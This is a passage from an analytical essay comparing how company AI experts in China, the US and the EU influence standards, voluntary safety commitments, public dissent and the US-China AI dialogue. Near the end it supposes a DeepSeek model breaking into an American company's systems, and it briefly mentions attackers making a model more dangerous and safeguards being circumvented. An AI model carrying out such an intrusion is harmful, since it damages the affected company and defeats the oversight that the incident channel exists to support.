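The export controls are weak evidence that companies bargained with officials, because Xi also favours open models. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering tighter controls after meeting large technology companies about foreign access to China's best models. That month, laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that they felt no government pressure to stop publishing weights. Graylin and colleagues suggested that the laboratories had not been told, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the planned restriction was narrower than a ban on open weights. In October Concordia AI concluded that the new controls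 were "not the end of open weight", which supports the last explanation. Companies may have argued for that result, or officials may never have intended anything broader.

The travel approvals show that the state's dependence on experts does not always give them bargaining power. Agencies restrict these people because their knowledge is valuable, which supports part of the bargaining argument, but an engineer who cannot easily leave the country has fewer alternatives and therefore less bargaining power. DeepSeek's funding terms suggest that companies have more bargaining power than their staff, since Liang kept control even though the state fund got voting rights.

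Truex's idea of bounds fits most of the cases better than either reading alone. Officials accept advice about what a model can do and what a test costs, while political control of content stays outside the discussion. The bounds can change. Loss of control was a medium-to-low priority for CAICT in November 2025 and a central subject of TC260's framework ten months later, so a company expert who raises it now is repeating an official concern. A harder test of Truex's idea would be an expert who publicly opposed one of the political requirements and was still invited to help draft the next standard.

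## Comparison with experts from Western AI companies

Western governments also drop experts for political reasons. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models for the US government. Asia Society attributes the removal to Burns's earlier work for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Department of War. No comparable dismissal from a Chinese expert committee is publicly known.

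Company experts in China, the United States and the European Union still work under quite different conditions.

| Point | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the expert | Ministries choose committee members, and companies probably choose most of their own delegates | The government appoints its officials, and companies decide whom to send to meetings | National standards bodies admit experts, often at a company's suggestion |
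| What makes the expert credible | Work on models, the employer's standing, earlier standards work | Work on the most advanced models | Technical skill and knowledge of procedure |
| Disclosure of interests | Employer's name, seldom more | Employer, plus company reports on lobbying | Employer, plus a register of lobbyists |
| Visibility of influence | Drafts public, comments mostly private | Many comments public, meetings private | Many comments on laws public, committee work mostly private |
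| Public dissent | Warnings about the technology, but no known resignation over a government decision | Open letters and resignations | Legal protection for people who report breaches |
| Disagreement between company and government | Company objects in private and still needs a filing number | Company can object in public, and agencies can investigate it | Company can refuse a voluntary code, but the law still applies |

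### Selection and credibility

The EU's AI Act depends on technical standards being written by the committee JTC 21, which is run by two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Experts, including those from companies, usually join through their national standards body rather than the European Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that more than half of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies.

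Companies also hold about half the seats on TC28 and make up 56 percent of the organisations that drafted GB/T 45654-2025, so their strong presence is not unique to China. The EU does more to include other groups by helping to fund standards work by organisations that represent consumers, trade unions and small businesses, although these organisations have no vote on the final text. No consumer association helped draft GB/T 45654-2025.

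European standards, like Chinese ones, also have more force than the word "voluntary" suggests. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act. The company may prove compliance in another way, but this usually takes more work.

In the United States, company researchers gain much of their credibility from working on the most advanced models. Since April 2024, US nuclear security officials and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to find out whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. They also worked with Anthropic to develop filters that detect dangerous nuclear questions. Government scientists could check much of what Anthropic's researchers told them, so this work is better evidence of the researchers'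 expertise than a committee seat is.

CAISI has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. Asia Society finds that CnAISDA, the network of Chinese safety institutes, seems to have good relations with Chinese developers but hasn't worked as closely with them on testing. Close cooperation between CAISI and American companies has a political drawback, because it can strengthen Beijing's belief that American labs are becoming part of the US national security system.

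### What the public can see

American law requires companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies to report every quarter what they spent and which subjects they raised. The EU keeps a public register of lobbyists. Chinese committee rosters list each member's workplace and sometimes their job title, but not their financial interests.

Lobbying reports, however, cover only part of a company's influence. They would show some of its direct advocacy but not, for example, its grant to a professor who later advises an agency. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of regulatory capture in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the control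 of information.

Most of those interviewed were concerned that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none at all. Their answers are informed opinion and don't measure how often companies succeed in capturing regulators. But the same channels of influence exist in China. The Tencent Research Institute tried to set the agenda in much the same way when it proposed "deep synthesis" as a better name for deepfakes.

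A company's policy requests are sometimes easier to trace in the United States than in China. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI developers from a patchwork of state laws. The White House published the submission, along with more than 10,000 others. That July, in its AI Action Plan, the White House told agencies to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. Google and others had also complained about state laws, so the match doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the change. But the submission shows what OpenAI requested in its own words, and the record of China's 2023 measures on generative AI contains no equivalent.

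Some American work has since become less visible. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its model evaluations while agencies carried out a new executive order. The order provides for a classified test of models' hacking abilities. A company researcher's advice on that test would be no more visible to the public than advice to the CAC.

### Promises to the White House

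Chinese and Western companies look most alike in their pledges. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight promises to the White House about safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. As with the AI Safety Commitments, a public body brought the companies together, and there was no legal penalty for breaking a promise.

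Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done against 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight promises. For example, the promise to protect model weights became separate indicators for cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access to the weights. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever a document showed the company had done what it promised.

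OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent, or 54 percent in the conference proceedings version by Wang and colleagues. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against spies. Some of the 11 companies develop few models of their own, so the promise about model weights hardly applied to them.

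The American promises were more specific than the Chinese ones about extreme dangers. American companies promised to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, none of which appear in the testing clause of China's AI Safety Commitments. CAICT asked its signatories to report on their work, but the White House did not set up a way to monitor the companies' follow-through.

China therefore had better official follow-up, but outside scrutiny was better in the United States, where Wang and colleagues could score each company by name. A similar study of Chinese companies would be difficult because CAICT did not name those behind the 2025 disclosures. Wang and colleagues also recommend that promises be precise, suit the companies that make them and allow the public to check them. The Chinese text is too vague to meet the first of these recommendations.

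### Speaking out and leaving

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They signed as company staff, making a political demand that could slow their own employers' work. There is no known Chinese equivalent.

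Others resigned, including Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent but stayed in his job. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

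Staff at American AI companies have not always been free to criticise their employers. Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT Can Talk, but OpenAI Employees Sure Can't* (2024) that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the terms after the story appeared.

Most of these people criticised their employers, whereas the question about China is mainly whether an expert can criticise the state. The letter is a closer comparison because it was a request for the government to change course. Even so, American engineers rarely risk losing permission to travel for opposing a policy.

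### When company and government disagree

In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that everything the leading AI companies had done with the government had been voluntary. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reproduces the interview. The June executive order encourages developers to give the government access to certain powerful models up to 30 days before release, but they can refuse. Chinese developers, by contrast, must undergo a safety assessment to launch a public chatbot.

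American agencies have other means of pressure. The Commerce Department used export control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, out of concern that hostile governments or criminals could get around its safeguards. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed both companies for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

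Later in October the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could force it to change how it designs models. There is no public evidence that the commission was punishing either company for its political views. Both companies knew which agency was investigating them and on what legal grounds, and could challenge its demands in court.

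In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta gave up the code's simpler way of showing compliance with the AI Act, but its obligations under the Act did not change. Jack Ma criticized Chinese regulators about as bluntly in 2020, and his company Ant lost its planned stock market listing within days.

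### Can Chinese company experts form an epistemic community?

The contrast suggests a simple argument about Haas's idea of an epistemic community:

1. An epistemic community needs members who judge evidence independently.
2. Chinese company experts answer to both an employer and the party-state.
3. They therefore cannot belong to an epistemic community.

The question of independence arises from Haas's claim that members would withdraw from a policy debate if evidence undermined their beliefs, not from the four things he said they share. This condition is about how people respond to evidence, and a company salary doesn't automatically prevent someone from meeting it. A company scientist may accept an unwelcome result that a university professor rejects after a career spent defending the opposite view.

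Haas's *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) describes how an epistemic community influenced industry as well as governments. DuPont, the largest maker of these chemicals, opposed strict controls for years. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported new evidence of damage to the ozone layer, it announced that it would stop making them. The evidence was probably not its only reason, since DuPont also hoped to sell substitutes, but its scientists could bring that evidence to their managers.

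The claim that Chinese company experts serve two masters, their employer and the party-state, is broadly true, given the state's powers over filing, appointments and travel. But it affects some questions much more than others. An employer may want a cheaper safety test while officials want a stricter one. The expert might still give an honest estimate of what the test can detect. On political content, the employer and the party-state both want the expert to keep quiet.

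The argument also excludes too many people. Chinese academics work at institutions that the party-state directs, yet some have reached common positions with foreign scientists. Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, for example, signed statements on "red lines" for AI alongside Western researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. If answering to the party-state rules out membership, it rules them out too. A researcher's employer would then make no difference, although the argument treats it as half of the problem.

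A common objection is that Western company experts aren't independent either. They may own shares in their employer, and the capture research describes many ways in which companies influence the people who advise governments. Burns's removal shows that political loyalties can also matter more than technical skill. Applied evenly, the argument against Chinese company experts would exclude most company experts everywhere, which may be correct but isn't specific to China.

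Independence also comes in degrees. DeepSeek's researchers published evidence that attackers could make the company's model more dangerous. This suggests that they could report a technical result against their employer's commercial interest, at least when the employer agreed to publish it. Hubinger had more freedom, since he could publicly estimate the risk of extinction while working for a company building the technology. An American who resigned in protest could go further still. A Chinese company researcher might therefore be independent enough to judge how well a safeguard works but not to say whether the state should require chatbots to protect "socialist core values".

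The objection about shared technical tests is less convincing. Researchers in both countries use some of the same tests. For example, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 both have scores on CyberGym, the software vulnerability test. A shared test meets one of Haas's conditions, a common way to decide whether a claim is true, but it doesn't give people a common policy. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, while Anthropic keeps its weights private.

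The conclusion that no Chinese company expert can belong to an epistemic community is therefore too strong. It is more convincing for standards managers, whose job is to represent an employer, than for researchers working on a narrow technical question. Whether any of those researchers belong to such a community depends on whom they work with and what they agree on.

### The World Internet Conference report

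The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) covers the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report. Its contributors include staff from Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Ant, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax, as well as European academics and researchers from SaferAI, a French non-profit.

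The report contains a fair amount of common ground. It divides AI's dangers into five groups, from criminal misuse to catastrophic risks such as loss of control. It finds that misuse, false information and failures in critical systems are already causing harm, while the conditions that could lead to catastrophe are still poorly understood. For dangers that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests before deployment, thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down.

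Those recommendations go further than the AI Safety Commitments, which have no threshold at which a company must stop. All six of these companies, or their parent groups, signed the commitments. If their staff personally supported the report's advice, they accepted a stricter standard than their employers had promised to meet, which would be good evidence of independent judgement.

The list of contributors can't establish this, however, because it includes people who only supplied material or comments. A contributor from Alibaba could have objected to the thresholds and still be on the list. An 11-member group wrote the text, and its members all came from Chinese universities and institutes or from the World Internet Conference itself. None worked for an AI company, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was not among them. The report also contains a disclaimer that its conclusions do not represent the position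 of any individual, institution or country.

The report's evidence is easier to check. Its comparison of model abilities uses data from DeepSeek and two outside research groups, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, which developers in many countries follow. The report also assesses how well 24 countries were prepared for the risks, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. An expert in London or Beijing could dispute that figure by examining the same laws and institutions, so the report meets Haas's condition of shared tests more clearly than it shows a shared policy.

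No contributor came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another leading Western AI developer. The closest was the Shanghai subsidiary of Nokia, the Finnish maker of network equipment. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI had no contributors either. Chinese company staff were therefore working with foreign academics and non-profit groups rather than with their counterparts at American laboratories.

Several contributors also take part in Chinese policymaking. Wei Kai is secretary-general of MIIT's AI committee, and Zhang Linghan and Lenovo's Hu Yongqi helped draft GB/T 45654-2025. The report lists Bao Chenfu under Baidu, which makes it more likely that the drafter of the same name also worked there. These people could bring ideas from the report into domestic committees, or bring official positions into the report. The second is a serious possibility because the World Internet Conference has close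 links with the CAC.

### The US–China dialogue on AI

Neither government has given company staff a visible role in the AI dialogue that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start in May 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), an article in the newsletter AI Safety in China, noted soon after the summit that it was unclear how participation would work. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups.

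American executives including Elon Musk, Apple's Tim Cook and executives from Meta accompanied Trump to Beijing, according to The Wire China's *The Chinese Companies That Made the Trump-Xi Dinner Cut* (2026). The leaders of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek were not at the state banquet, but The Wire China found several manufacturers there, including the appliance maker Haier. This suggests that Beijing did not want to present its AI developers as part of the talks. However, the guest list may only reflect which companies trade with the United States, and a dinner is poor evidence of who advises on AI safety.

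Accounts of the only earlier dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, differ on how much technical expertise the delegations had. Carnegie Endowment describes a mismatch between American technical experts, who wanted to discuss extreme risks, and Chinese foreign policy experts, who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Asia Society says technical expertise was badly lacking and describes the American side as mostly generalists from the State Department and the National Security Council. The two may be using "technical" differently, since an official who specialises in technology policy may never have tested a model. Neither account mentions company staff in either delegation.

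China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the US had held their first discussion of AI during the eighth round of their trade and economic talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days later, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to meet again in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

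American company employees had tried to influence the agenda from outside. After their July letter, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which urged the two governments to discuss pacing in September. The phrase it shares with the letter suggests that the letter, or the debate around it, reached the think tank. Xinhua's short summary of the agreement does not mention pacing, so there is no sign that the final terms included it.

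Some proposals from Chinese academics fit the outcome better. On 12 May, before the summit began, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called for technical exchanges on safety evaluation and for ways to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made similar suggestions two days later. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the plan for the November meeting in Shenzhen was to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Officials may have taken these ideas from the academics, but both were common in the field, and the Americans could equally have proposed them.

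All the Chinese experts in that May newsletter came from universities or think tanks. Developers have since become more willing to discuss the subject in public. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, notes that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie have spoken about safety evaluation and responsible deployment on the way to human-level AI. Their public remarks don't show that either of them advises negotiators, though Liang has met the premier.

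Bessent said after the November summit that Trump and Xi had agreed there that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Leaders can make such a broad political commitment without much help from engineers. Sharing test methods requires more of that help, because the people who know most about testing advanced models work in small teams at the leading laboratories.

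Asia Society argues that any agreement will need a way to get advice from the laboratories as well as from government testers. CnAISDA, whose known members are institutes and universities, is the obvious technical partner on the Chinese side. A company such as Alibaba would probably have to share its knowledge through CAICT or another member. CAISI already has direct agreements with American developers, so their researchers would have a more direct way to contribute to the talks.

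EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. A developer is often the first to notice that its model has done something dangerous, and it holds the records that explain why. If a DeepSeek model broke into an American company's systems, officials in Beijing would need DeepSeek's engineers to explain what happened before they could give Washington a useful answer.
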